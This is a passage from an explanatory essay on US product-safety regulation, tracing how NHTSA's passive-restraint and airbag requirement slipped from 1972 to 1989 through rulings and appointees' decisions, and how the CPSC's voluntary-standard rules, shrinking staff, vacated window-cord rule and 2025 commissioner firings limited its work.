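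NHTSA had admitted as much in its notices, calling this dummy the best available and promising a better one. It also promised not to penalize a carmaker if the dummies caused the difference between two test results. The court called that promise "illusory" because NHTSA would decide when the dummies were to blame. In December 1972 the court ordered NHTSA to write proper specifications for the dummy and to delay the passive-restraint requirement until a reasonable time afterward. It also told NHTSA to make allowance for convertibles and sports cars, since a soft-top car could never pass a rollover test in which the dummy had to stay inside.

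Judge William Miller dissented in part, warning that the ruling would "postpone indefinitely" a device that promised to save lives. He thought that only the injury limits had to be objective and that the companies could help develop the test equipment. The majority had the better argument, since I think most engineers would agree that a pass-or-fail limit means little without a repeatable way to measure it. NHTSA fixed the problem fairly quickly. Rhule reports in a paper on crash-test dummies that the agency developed new specifications and created a separate part of the federal regulations for them in 1973.

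### The interlock

From August 1973 the rule gave carmakers three options, two of them using passive restraints. The court's ruling on the test dummy postponed those two indefinitely and left only the interlock. Ford then asked the same court to send the interlock rule back too, because the belts used with the interlock had to pass the same invalid dummy test. The court instead applied an older seat-belt standard to the belts, reasoning that sending the rule back would only delay a device that nobody in the case opposed.

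Drivers did oppose interlocks. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1979) wrote in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that interlocks raised belt use for a while but irritated people so much that many disabled them. The ban Congress passed in October 1974 also covered continuous warning buzzers. The same act gave Congress a veto over any future occupant-protection standard that carmakers could not meet with seat belts alone.

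Congress's ban on interlocks and buzzers left a flaw in the passive-restraint standard, although it did not postpone passive restraints. In April 1974, at a manufacturer's suggestion, NHTSA had agreed to allow an ordinary latch on automatic belts so that people could get out easily after a crash. It had also required an interlock and a buzzer to discourage them from leaving the belt undone. When Congress banned those devices, NHTSA removed them from the standard but still allowed the latch. Seven years later, it cited the latch as a reason to repeal the entire passive-restraint requirement.

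In 1975 NHTSA moved the date for passive restraints by one more year, to August 31, 1976.

### Coleman's demonstration and Adams's mandate

In June 1976 William Coleman, Gerald Ford's Secretary of Transportation, reopened the question of whether to require passive restraints. He scheduled a public hearing for August 3 and proposed to let carmakers keep using ordinary lap and shoulder belts for another year, according to his announcement, held by the Ford Presidential Library. On December 6, a month after Ford lost the presidential election, Coleman suspended the passive-restraint requirement without setting a new date.

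Coleman accepted that passive restraints worked and that carmakers could build them at a reasonable cost. He refused to require them because he expected the public to resist, as it had resisted the interlock. He proposed instead to contract with four carmakers for up to 500,000 cars with passive restraints, so that people could get used to them before a mandate.

Coleman's successor under Jimmy Carter, Brock Adams, reopened the matter four months later. Adams agreed with Coleman about the technology and the cost but interpreted the interlock episode differently. He thought drivers had hated the interlock because it forced them to do something, which a passive restraint would not. Adams saw no need for a demonstration and issued a new mandate in 1977. It would apply to the largest cars from the 1982 model year, medium-sized ones a year later, and all cars from September 1983.

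That was seven years after the August 1976 date. Adams chose most of the delay himself, to give manufacturers time to prepare and the public time to become familiar with the devices. Small cars came last because they had less room for an airbag.

Ralph Nader and his organization Public Citizen sued over the wait. The 1966 Act required standards to take effect within a year unless the Secretary showed "good cause", and Nader and Public Citizen argued that economic hardship did not qualify. They also suspected that Adams had chosen a slow timetable to avoid a veto in Congress. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm, also sued, but argued that the evidence for airbags was too thin to justify a mandate.

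In February 1979 Wright rejected both challenges. He reasoned that a rule that forces new technology has to take account of what manufacturers can build and what the public will accept, and that this was good cause for a long lead time. The court found only one event in the record that hinted at fear of a veto. Congress had in any case let the rule stand.

The Foundation's doubts about reliability had some basis. NHTSA had run more than 2,000 crash tests of airbags, 188 of them with human volunteers, but only about 12,000 cars with airbags were on American roads. More people had died in frontal crashes in those cars than the tests predicted. The court thought the numbers too small, and several of the crashes too unusual, to outweigh the tests. It also noted that three airbags had gone off by accident without causing a collision or injury.

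Another objection was that an inflating bag could hurt a child sitting too close. The court accepted that newer inflators would start more gently, which proved too optimistic. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) acknowledges that early airbags later killed some children and adults.

### The repeal of 1981

In February 1981 Andrew Lewis, Ronald Reagan's first Secretary of Transportation, reopened the rulemaking because of the car industry's economic troubles. In April NHTSA delayed the passive-restraint requirement for large cars by a year, to September 1982. In October it repealed the requirement, ten months before the new deadline, as the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982) notes.

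In 1977 NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned automatic belts for about 99 percent, nearly all with the latch. NHTSA did not say that the technology had failed, but it reasoned that many people would undo the belt once and never fasten it again, in which case the standard might save few lives. The standard would also cost about $1 billion, and NHTSA worried that the public would turn against safety rules generally after paying for something that didn't work.

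The reasoning was coherent within its limits, but it had the odd effect of excusing the carmakers from complying at all because they had chosen the way of complying that was likely to do the least good.

State Farm and a trade association of insurers sued. The appeals court in Washington ruled for them in June 1982 and in August set a new compliance date of September 1983. The carmakers doubted they could meet it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *It's seat belts or air bags, court tells US carmakers* (1982). In October NHTSA, relying on what manufacturers had said, told the court that September 1985 was the earliest practicable date. The Supreme Court took the case in November, and the appeals court recalled its mandate.

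### The reasoning in State Farm

The carmakers' association argued that repealing a rule was like never having issued it, so the courts should barely review the repeal. White replied that the 1966 Act provided for review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard and drew no distinction among them. Repeal also differs from never having acted, because an agency that issues a final rule has concluded on the evidence that the rule serves the purpose of the law. If the agency later abandons the rule, it contradicts that conclusion and must explain why.

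The appeals court had gone further and demanded especially convincing reasons, because Congress seemed to favor passive restraints. Congress had let Adams's rule stand in 1977, and in 1980 each house had backed some form of airbag requirement in a bill that never became law. White rejected this part of the ruling. Congress might have let the rule stand out of deference to NHTSA, and in 1979 the House had voted overwhelmingly for a restriction on passive restraints. NHTSA therefore faced only the ordinary "hard look" test.

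All nine justices agreed that NHTSA failed that test on airbags. The standard accepted either airbags or automatic belts, and NHTSA had found a fault in one kind of belt. Even if it was right about the fault, the obvious response was to stop accepting that belt and keep the rest of the standard. NHTSA needed a further reason to drop the standard altogether.

NHTSA offered no further reason. In its October 1981 analysis, it still described airbag technology as sound and effective, yet "not one sentence" of its explanation for the repeal discussed requiring airbags alone. In court, the carmakers' lawyers supplied reasons, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. White refused to consider them, because courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. He added that agencies don't have to examine every conceivable alternative,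 but this one was already part of the standard NHTSA was repealing.

The Court split five to four on automatic belts. NHTSA had said it couldn't count on belt use rising by even 5 percentage points, whereas the appeals court put the increase needed to justify the cost at 13. Surveys had found much larger differences between cars with automatic belts and cars with manual ones. Belt use was 84 percent in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts and 34 percent in those with manual belts. In 1978 and 1979 Chevrolet Chevettes, it was 72 percent with automatic belts and 34 percent with manual ones. NHTSA answered that the cars with automatic belts also had interlocks and that their buyers weren't typical.

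White accepted that NHTSA could judge how far such surveys applied to everyone. But he thought it had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once someone has latched it, keeps working until someone undoes it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts at least occasionally, and these people might easily end up wearing them nearly all the time. (A figure in one of the opinion's footnotes is also awkward for NHTSA. General Motors sold its 1980 Chevettes with automatic belts but no interlock, and belt use was still 70 percent, against 31 percent with manual belts. The buyers may still have been unusual.)

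NHTSA had also dismissed automatic belts that have no latch but let out enough slack for the occupant to climb out. It had grouped them with interlocks as devices that compel people to use belts, and said people would fear being trapped. Yet in 1978 it had approved a belt of this kind from General Motors and found no serious problem with escape. White wrote that the agency could change its mind but had to explain why.

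Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA's explanation about detachable belts was adequate. Rehnquist noted that the repeal followed the election of a president from another party, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess costs and benefits. He still joined the majority on airbags, where NHTSA had given no explanation.

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering it to require airbags or setting a deadline. NHTSA could have repealed the standard again if it gave better reasons.

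The decision protects a proposed standard much less than a final one, since White agreed that an agency may decline to issue a standard when it is unsure the standard will work. If the passive-restraint standard had still been a proposal in 1981, Lewis and Raymond Peck could have let it lapse, as the pedestrian bumper rule did, with little legal risk. It was protected because Adams had made it final, even though no carmaker had yet had to comply.

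### Dole's rule and its trap door

Elizabeth Dole, who had succeeded Lewis, issued the replacement in July 1984. Carmakers would have to put passive restraints in some of their cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989, six years later than Adams had planned. They could still use automatic belts with a latch. To encourage better systems, NHTSA would count a car with an airbag or another non-belt system as 1.5 cars toward a manufacturer's quota during the phase-in (NHTSA 1984).

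This time the department did consider requiring airbags in every car. It estimated they would cost $320 more per car than manual belts, and carmakers put the figure much higher. Replacing a used airbag would cost about $800, so many owners might never do it. Few buyers seemed willing to pay more than $400 for an airbag. Some also feared the chemicals in it or thought it might go off by accident. Dole considered these fears largely unfounded but thought people would get over them more easily if airbags were only one of several options. According to the Justice Department's later brief in *Geier v. American Honda*, she also worried about a backlash in which people disabled their airbags.

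The rule also contained an escape clause, which its critics called a trap door. The passive requirement would end if, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws requiring seat belt use that met certain conditions. This gave carmakers that disliked passive restraints a strong reason to support belt laws. Insurers wanted both, and complained that every state law they helped to pass could bring the federal rule closer to repeal.

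Insurers, state insurance commissioners and the state of New York challenged the rule. In September 1986 the D.C. Circuit held in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986) that it was too early to rule on the trap door. Twenty states with 60 percent of the population had passed belt laws, but apparently none of these laws met Dole's conditions. Missouri's law, for example, carried a $5 penalty, according to a timeline on The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site. The court thought the trap door would probably never open, and said the challengers could come back if it was about to open.

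New York also argued that Dole should have required airbags, or belts without a latch, or both. The court rejected this argument on the merits because Dole had considered each option and given reasons, including surveys in which 10 to 20 percent of people said they would probably cut a belt they couldn't unlatch. The fairly weak replacement therefore passed the same test in 1986 that the repeal had failed in 1983, because Dole's department had explained its decision and Lewis's had not.

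Judge Abner Mikva, who had written the 1982 decision against the repeal, dissented in part. He thought Dole had barely considered the most natural alternative, having both belt laws and passive restraints. This seems right as a matter of policy, since the two protect people in different kinds of crashes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987. By then the phase-in had begun, so the lawsuit added no delay.

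### How airbags won

Dole's rule allowed carmakers to install automatic belts instead of airbags, but buyers thought airbags were safer. Albaum recounts that Ford and General Motors helped develop airbags, then opposed passive-restraint rules until the early 1990s, when driver airbags turned out to help sell cars. By the 1992 model year, carmakers had produced 10 million vehicles with a driver airbag.

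In 1991 Congress ended carmakers' choice between belts and airbags. According to *49 CFR Part 571*, a NHTSA notice, the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in new light trucks, vans and sport utility vehicles from the 1999 model year. Carmakers had already built about 56 million vehicles with airbags by the end of the 1996 model year, so the law mainly ensured that the remaining models would get them and that no carmaker could go back to belts alone.

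General Motors' record suggests that the market would not have delivered airbags without a rule. In 1970, with a federal deadline approaching, the company planned passive protection for every 1975 car. The deadline slipped, and by the late 1970s the whole country had about 12,000 cars with airbags. Demand grew quickly around 1990, but only after a federal rule had required carmakers to offer buyers some kind of passive restraint. One case can't settle the general question, as Albaum says, and cheaper and better airbags might eventually have sold without a rule.

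### Where the years went

The date for passive restraints in all new cars slipped from January 1972 to September 1989, a total of 17 years and eight months.

Real technical doubt caused the first nineteen months of delay, when NHTSA was still working out how to test a new device. The interlock option, which carmakers requested and the White House may have encouraged, added the next two years.

The courts directly caused a year of delay at most, between 1975 and 1976. NHTSA shares the blame for that year, since it had known for some time that its dummy was inadequate. The 1972 ruling was arguably also partly responsible for the interlock backlash because it removed the alternatives, though most carmakers had already chosen the interlock. After 1972 the courts mostly helped the standard, upholding it in 1979 and undoing its repeal in 1983.

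Congress did not move the date, but its ban on interlocks gave Coleman his main argument for waiting, and the threat of a congressional veto may have made Adams more cautious.

The presidents' appointees account for the other thirteen years. Seven came under Coleman and Adams, and six came from the Reagan administration's repeal and its replacement. Any mandate would have needed part of this time as lead time, and some of the carmakers' worries about small cars and children were genuine. But carmakers had had a final rule to prepare for since November 1970. Each time an administration canceled a deadline, they could stop preparing, and the next administration then had to give them years to start again. In 1982, a year after the repeal, they told NHTSA they would need until at least 1985 to comply with a standard that had been due to take effect that September.

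| Date | Who decided, and on what ground | All new cars to comply by | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | NHTSA announced its aim because few people wore belts | January 1972 | – |
| May 1970 to March 1971 | NHTSA gave carmakers more time for development | August 1973 | 19 months |
| February 1972 | NHTSA allowed interlocks instead, at carmakers' request | August 1975 | 2 years |
| December 1972 | Appeals court found the test dummy not objective | No date until NHTSA specified a new dummy | See 1975 |
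| October 1974 | Congress banned interlocks after complaints from drivers | No change | None |
| 1975 | NHTSA extended the date | August 1976 | 1 year |
| December 1976 | Coleman suspended the requirement, fearing public resistance | No date | See 1977 |
| 1977 | Adams restored it, with a long lead time for production | September 1983 | 7 years |
| February 1979 | Appeals court upheld Adams's rule | September 1983 | None |
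| October 1981 | NHTSA repealed it, expecting people to detach the belts | No date | See 1984 |
| June 1983 | Supreme Court found the repeal inadequately explained | No date | See 1984 |
| July 1984 | Dole issued a new rule with a phase-in and a trap door | September 1989 | 6 years |
| September 1986 | Appeals court turned away the challenge to Dole's rule | September 1989 | None |
| 1991 | Congress required airbags specifically | September 1997 for cars, September 1998 for light trucks | New requirement |

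## The Consumer Product Safety Commission: voluntary standards, small budgets and vacant seats

In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned NHTSA's decision to repeal the passive-restraint standard because the agency had not explained that decision well. An administration that dislikes regulation has fewer repeals to defend in court if the agency finishes few rules. The CPSC still has most of the powers Congress gave it in 1972, and it covers about 15,000 types of product. But since 1981 Congress has made it harder for the CPSC to write rules, the agency's staff has fallen by half, and at times it has had too few commissioners to hold a valid vote.

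In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, proposed abolishing the CPSC. Congress refused, but the law it passed that August to preserve the agency also changed how the CPSC could write safety standards.

### The 1981 amendments

The amendments put voluntary standards ahead of binding ones. A voluntary standard is a product specification written by an industry or a standards body that companies are not legally required to follow. According to Claims Journal (2007), the amendments required the CPSC to accept such a standard if it was likely to reduce the risk significantly.

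The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard if complying with it "would eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk of injury and the industry is likely to comply substantially. To issue a binding rule, the commissioners must therefore find that the voluntary standard is too weak or that too few companies will follow it.

Much depends on how commissioners interpret "adequately", which the Act does not define. Suppose nearly every manufacturer follows an industry standard that prevents 70 of the 100 injuries a product would otherwise cause each year. Commissioners who think the remaining 30 are too many can still write a rule, but they have to defend that judgment with evidence, while those who would rather not regulate only have to call the standard adequate.

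Congress also wrote a cost test into the statute. The CPSC must publish an analysis of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives, and find that the benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk of injury. Reagan's executive order placed similar demands on NHTSA, but a president can revoke an executive order, and companies generally can't sue to enforce one. Only Congress can repeal the CPSC's cost test, and any company that objects to a rule can ask a court to apply it.

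The amendments simplified rulemaking in one respect, by dropping the 1972 procedure that gave outsiders the first chance to draft a standard.

The courts have disagreed about how closely to check the CPSC's findings. In 1978 a federal appeals court in the South, ruling on a standard for swimming pool slides, read the Act's "substantial evidence" test as stricter than ordinary review. The appeals court in Washington later rejected that reading. In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Florence Pan (2023) treated the test as identical to ordinary review and called substantial evidence "not a high bar". In her view, CPSC rules are hard to defend because the commissioners have to make so many findings, and a court can strike down a rule over a mistake in any one of them.

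### What the CPSC may tell the public

A warning can protect people even when there is no rule, but section 6(b) of the Act limits what the CPSC can say about a particular company's product. Before the agency releases information that would identify a manufacturer to the public, it must normally send the company a summary and give it time to comment. Congress set this period at 30 days in 1972 and cut it to 15 in 2008. The agency must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and releasing it is fair. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that these limits apply even when somebody requests the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

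The 1981 amendments added a tighter restriction on the most useful information, the reports companies must make to the CPSC when they learn that one of their products may have a dangerous defect. The CPSC generally has to keep these reports secret unless it has filed a complaint against the company, agreed on a remedy with it, or received its consent to publish. There are other exceptions, including one for imminent hazards.

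Congress had a fair reason for part of this restriction, because the CPSC receives many unverified reports and a false accusation could ruin a small manufacturer. But the agency can usually warn the public sooner if the company cooperates, so the restriction also gives the company some influence over what the warning says and when it appears.

A mistake by CPSC staff showed how much the rule can conceal. By early 2019 they had released injury data to outsiders without removing the manufacturers' names. Consumer Reports, the product-testing and advocacy organization, received some of the data and used it to link infant deaths to a Fisher-Price sleeper. That April the company recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers. In *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026*, the CPSC's inspector general, Christopher Dentel (2025), correctly lists the release as a data breach and an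 example of weak internal controls, though many parents found out about the sleeper because of it.

### Window-blind cords

Young children can strangle on the cords that raise and lower window blinds. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) counts 209 fatal and near-miss strangulations of children aged eight or younger between January 2009 and December 2021, or about 16 a year. These are only the cases that reached the agency.

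The industry had known about the danger since at least 1996, when its trade association, the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA), adopted a voluntary standard that limited cord length, required warning tags and got rid of cords ending in a loop. The WCMA has revised the standard seven times since. In January 2015 the CPSC gave notice that it was considering a binding rule for all corded blinds.

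In 2018 the WCMA removed the hazard from "stock" blinds, which factories make before anyone orders them, by requiring them to be cordless, keep their cords out of reach, or have only a very short cord. According to the CPSC, sales of stock blinds then rose, even though some had doubled in price.

The new requirement did not cover custom blinds, which make up 44 percent of units sold and a larger share of revenue, and can cost up to $5,000 each. The 2018 standard made a plastic wand the default for these, but customers could usually order a cord instead. The cord could be up to 40 percent of the blind's height. Blinds that worked by a continuous loop had to come with a tension device to hold the loop taut, but the buyer or installer had to fix it to the wall. The CPSC objected that people could leave the device off, and that a child's head might fit through the loop even with the device in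 place. Several of the reported incidents involved loops with tension devices installed.

On January 7, 2022, the CPSC published two proposals, applying the 1981 test in both and reaching different conclusions. It found the voluntary standard adequate for stock blinds and for the inner cords of all blinds. So it wrote no standard of its own for these and instead declared that a blind with cords the voluntary standard forbids was a "substantial product hazard", the legal ground for a recall. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022) records five comments, all in support.

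The CPSC found that companies were following the voluntary standard for operating cords on custom blinds, but that the standard was too weak. It proposed to hold custom blinds to the same requirements as stock ones, and received 2,060 written comments. The four sitting commissioners approved the final rule unanimously in November 2022, nearly eight years after the first notice. Staff estimated that the rule would cost a household as little as $24 each time it replaced its custom blinds, about every ten years. Canada had put a similar rule into effect earlier in 2022, for every type of blind.

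The WCMA sued, and the court suspended the rule in January 2023 over the opposition of several consumer groups, according to Public Citizen's *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass’n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The court struck the rule down in September 2023.

The CPSC won the argument over the voluntary standard but lost on three other points. Although the WCMA said its standard was working, Pan held that the commissioners could reasonably aim to eliminate the risk altogether and had good evidence that the industry's standard would not do so.

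The agency had estimated the rule's benefits from its database of 209 incidents, but did not publish the incident reports during the rulemaking. The WCMA got about a third of them, heavily redacted, through freedom of information requests, and received a summary spreadsheet only after it sued. The reports mattered because the CPSC could not tell whether the blind was stock or custom in 123 of the 209 cases. The WCMA also suspected that one type of shade, which it had since dealt with, had caused a spike in injuries in 2009 and 2010. The CPSC cited victims' privacy and a confidentiality clause in the Act, but the court said the agency could have blacked out the personal details.

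The cost estimate was also wrong. The CPSC based it on prices from the online catalogs of two large retailers, almost all of them for stock blinds. Custom blinds cost more, as the agency acknowledged, so its whole range of estimates was too low. The court also found basic arithmetic errors, including a calculation that put 54.4 percent of 134,867 at zero.

Finally, the commissioners gave the industry only 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters called this unworkable. The commissioners' staff recommended one or two years, depending on the product, and explained that waiting would reduce safety only a little because most of the old blinds would stay in homes for years anyway. The commissioners relied instead on one manufacturer, Safe T Shade, which said 180 days was plenty. The court called this choice arbitrary.

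These mistakes were avoidable. The deadline is the hardest to excuse because the commissioners had a written warning from their staff and still risked the whole rule for a few extra months of benefit. More careful staff would have avoided the cost error by using the right prices, but the higher figure would also have made it harder to find a "reasonable relationship" between costs and benefits, since the agency had estimated the benefits at only about $23 million.

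The 1981 preference for voluntary standards probably helped delay the rule, though it did not defeat it in court. The CPSC had to keep assessing a standard that the industry kept revising. The WCMA presented another draft in January 2022, the month the CPSC proposed the rule, and approved it that August, while the agency was preparing its final rule.

The ruling left custom blinds under that revised standard, which took effect in June 2024. WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* says the standard eliminates free-hanging cords on custom products. But it still permits loops with tension devices, and retractable cords that extend up to 36 inches when pulled.

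The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, notes that a two-year-old died in July 2023, while the case was still in court. The rule might well not have saved this child, because it covered only blinds made after May 30, 2023. The harm from losing the rule grows slowly, as families keep buying custom blinds that may hang in a window for a decade.

### When a voluntary standard is good enough

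The companies that make a product usually know more about it than the government does. They can revise a standard without a public rulemaking, at little cost to taxpayers, and they are unlikely to sue over a standard they wrote. The WCMA says its own standard has significantly reduced incidents and that its members have always treated it as mandatory. The CPSC agrees that compliance is high. For an agency with a small staff and thousands of products to watch, a decent voluntary standard that everyone follows can be more useful than an excellent rule that takes effect ten years later.

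The approach eventually worked for stock blinds. Under the 2018 standard, manufacturers removed the cord at the factory, so safety did not depend on how a buyer installed the blind. Because the standard covered all stock blinds, a company that went cordless had little reason to worry about losing customers to a rival with cheaper corded ones. The CPSC could then make the standard enforceable without a fight.

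But that took 22 years from the first standard. The big change in 2018 came three years after the CPSC threatened a rule, and the industry presented its 2022 revision in the same month as the agency's proposal. The timing suggests that a voluntary standard improves faster when the regulator could plausibly write its own, though it doesn't prove that the threat was the cause, since manufacturers also worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. The 2022 revision took effect in June 2024, more than a year after the CPSC's rule would have.

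Voluntary standards are weakest where the dangerous feature helps sell the product. The WCMA addressed cords on cheaper blinds first and let its members keep selling corded blinds to the customers who paid the most. Companies that write their own standard are unlikely to start with changes that might reduce their sales.

Voluntary standards are also weak against sellers who never agreed to them. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a finding by Peter Feldman, the CPSC's acting chairman, that almost 92 percent of the products in a group of recent recalls and warnings had ties to big online platforms such as Amazon, Temu and Shein. Anonymous overseas sellers have little reason to follow an American trade association's recommendations. Under the 1981 test, poor compliance is a ground for a binding rule, but to prove it the CPSC has to find, buy and test the products, which takes staff.

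### Money and staff

The CPSC had 891 employees and a budget of $41 million in 1981. The Reagan administration cut the staff sharply, and later budgets reduced it further. By 2007 the agency had about 400 full-time employees, less than half as many as in 1980, according to Claims Journal. That year a wave of imported toy recalls embarrassed the agency, and in 2008 Congress passed a product safety law that required specific rules and authorized more money.

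The CPSC's budget then recovered well, but its staff recovered only partly. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $135 million and 459 employees, which the Consumer Federation of America (2026) describes as cuts of 10 percent in funding and 14 percent in staff from 2025. This implies that the CPSC had about $150 million and funding for about 530 employees in 2025.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Budget in 2025 prices | Employees |
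|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $41 million | about $145 million | 891 |
| 2007 | about $63 million | about $97 million | about 400 |
| 2021 | $135 million | about $160 million | – |
| 2025 | about $150 million | about $150 million | about 530 funded, 445 at the end of the year |
| 2027 (requested) | $135 million | below $135 million | 459 |

The adjustment uses the consumer price index. The staff figures are not perfectly comparable, because some count people and others count full-time equivalents, where two half-time employees count as one.

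After inflation, the CPSC had about as much money in 2025 as in 1981, but 40 percent fewer positions because each employee now costs much more. Congress underfunded the agency from the Reagan years until 2007, then restored the money. The US population has grown by nearly half since 1981, so spending per person has fallen by about 30 percent. The 2025 budget comes to about $10,000 for each type of product the agency oversees. At the end of that year, it had one employee for every 34 types, counting support staff such as accountants.

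In a letter asking Congress for more money, Robert Adler (2021), then the acting chairman, described what this meant in practice. The CPSC investigated only about 3 percent of the incidents reported to it. When fully staffed, it had 32 people to inspect imports at 18 of more than 327 US ports. One or two lawyers, working part-time, were "taking on the largest retailer in the world". The same small legal team handled both recalls and fines, and it sensibly put recalls first, so fines came late. Congress had also just ordered the agency to hire more people to check small e-commerce shipments, without giving it the money to do so.

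Adler wrote as an individual commissioner arguing for a bigger budget, so he had good reason to choose striking examples. His comparison with NHTSA, which had more than seven times the CPSC's budget, is a little unfair because NHTSA passes most of its money on to the states as grants. But his operational figures are specific, and they explain much of the agency's behavior. If the CPSC can look into only one incident in 33, it will depend on companies to report their own defects and on trade associations to write the standards.

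He asked for $281 million a year, another $89 million for one year, and 1,040 employees. By 2025 the CPSC had a little over half that annual budget and about half that many employees.

Dentel reports that the agency's staff then fell from 525 to 445 during fiscal 2025, which he calls "unprecedented turnover". Support staff, such as those in finance and human resources, fell by more than 20 percent, while the field and laboratory staff who inspect and test products fell by about 8 percent. During a hiring freeze, the agency could not fill several important posts, including chief financial officer, budget officer and head of human resources. It also had no internal control auditor, the person who checks that the agency's own procedures work.

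The 2027 request would make these losses permanent. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) notes that the request projects no further cut below 459 employees. The agency's budget would return to its 2021 level in nominal dollars, after several years of high inflation.

### Losing the power to vote

The Act requires a quorum of three commissioners for the CPSC to vote on its decisions. If vacancies leave only two, they can act as a quorum for six months, after which the agency can't issue a rule. The CPSC lost its quorum this way in January 2007, and Congress had to pass temporary fixes. The toy recalls became a crisis that same year.

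Manufacturers have also challenged the clause in the 1972 Act that protects commissioners from being fired without cause. The WCMA argued in the window-cord case that the rule was void because the president could not fire the people who wrote it. The court struck down the rule on other grounds and did not decide the question.

In May 2025, President Donald Trump fired the agency's three Democratic commissioners, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. According to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026), the three had voted to keep representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, out of the agency's headquarters. The representatives had come to fire staff. The commissioners learned of their own firings by email later the same day. The Regulatory Review's *Stripping Agency Independence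 Has Condemned Americans to Death*, an essay by one of the three, says they were fired for refusing to push out expert staff.

A federal judge in Maryland reinstated the fired commissioners in June 2025, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in July by six votes to three. In June 2026 the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, and overturned the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials from being fired without cause. On September 22, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, applied the new decision to the CPSC and upheld the firings.

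One serious argument for this outcome is that voters elect a president partly to direct the agencies, and they can't hold anyone responsible for commissioners whom nobody can remove. A single head can also act faster than a divided commission. But the Act's limit of three commissioners from one party doesn't require a president to fill the other two seats. After the ruling, a president who fires commissioners and is slow to replace them can leave the agency without a quorum, even though its statute hasn't changed.

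This is roughly what happened in 2025. The firings left two commissioners, Feldman and Douglas Dziak. Before Dziak left in August, the two voted to delegate almost all of the commission's authority to the chairman, so that Feldman could continue alone. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*, a guide for companies, notes that no court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal. A company resisting an order from this period would therefore have had an extra argument against it, which is a reason for an agency to prefer voluntary recalls.

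Trump nominated William Hewes to Dziak's seat in October 2025. The Senate did not act on the nomination that year, so it went back to the White House, and Trump renominated him in January, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan* (2026). Two other people restored the quorum after one person had spent about a year running an agency designed for five. Karen Sessions took office on August 19, 2026, and Brien Lorenze on September 8, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

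The new quorum is not very secure. Feldman's term ended in October 2026, and the law lets him stay for at most one more year unless the Senate confirms him again. If he left and nobody replaced him, the six-month limit on operating with two commissioners would start again.

The administration has also revived Stockman's idea of abolishing the CPSC. Its fiscal 2026 budget request would have closed the agency and moved its work to the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*. The 2027 request recommended the move again. Abolishing the agency takes an act of Congress, but the administration fired its commissioners, froze its hiring and left its seats empty without one.

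### Two accounts of the agency in 2026

In its summary of the first year of Trump's second term, the CPSC reported a record number of recalls and warnings. It said it measured success by the unsafe products it kept away from consumers, "not by the number of new regulations it issues".

In October 2026 the CPSC publicized a new report by Dentel. According to its announcement, he credited the agency's leaders with a willingness to "embrace change and act decisively". He also praised their work on overdue internal policies, risk assessments and a new data analysis center for finding dangerous imports.

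A month later, Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) concluded the opposite. It reported that unsafe products were flooding the market after more than a year of cuts, and that former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever.

Both accounts could be true, because they mostly cover different things. An inspector general checks whether an agency keeps proper accounts, follows its own procedures and protects its data. The CPSC had real problems in these areas long before 2025. It failed to complete required annual reports to Congress three years in a row, and its finances fell into disorder after one key employee left. Dentel's praise for the people fixing this deserves some weight, since he had criticized their predecessors. But the agency chose which passages to quote, and even so it acknowledged in its announcement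 that he still listed risk management, resources and computer security as serious challenges. None of this shows whether the CPSC is catching more dangerous products.

Former employees are better placed to judge that, but those who lost their jobs or watched colleagues lose theirs may be less neutral.

The record number of recalls and warnings is also hard to interpret. A higher count could mean that the agency is working harder or that more dangerous products are on sale. The count combines recalls with warnings, in which the agency asks people to stop using a product without making the seller refund or repair anything. A more basic problem, according to Dentel's December 2025 report, is that the CPSC had trouble verifying its own performance measures, which made it hard to know whether its programs worked.

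Like NHTSA in the 1970s and 1980s, the CPSC now puts most of its effort into products already on sale rather than new safety standards, and its leaders say so openly. CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* reports on one stalled proposal, for stricter rules on button batteries in toys. Trista Hamsmith has campaigned for such rules after her 18-month-old daughter, Reese, died in December 2020, two months after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. Since September 2026 the commission has again had enough members to vote on such rules.

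## Deadlines and direct orders in later safety laws

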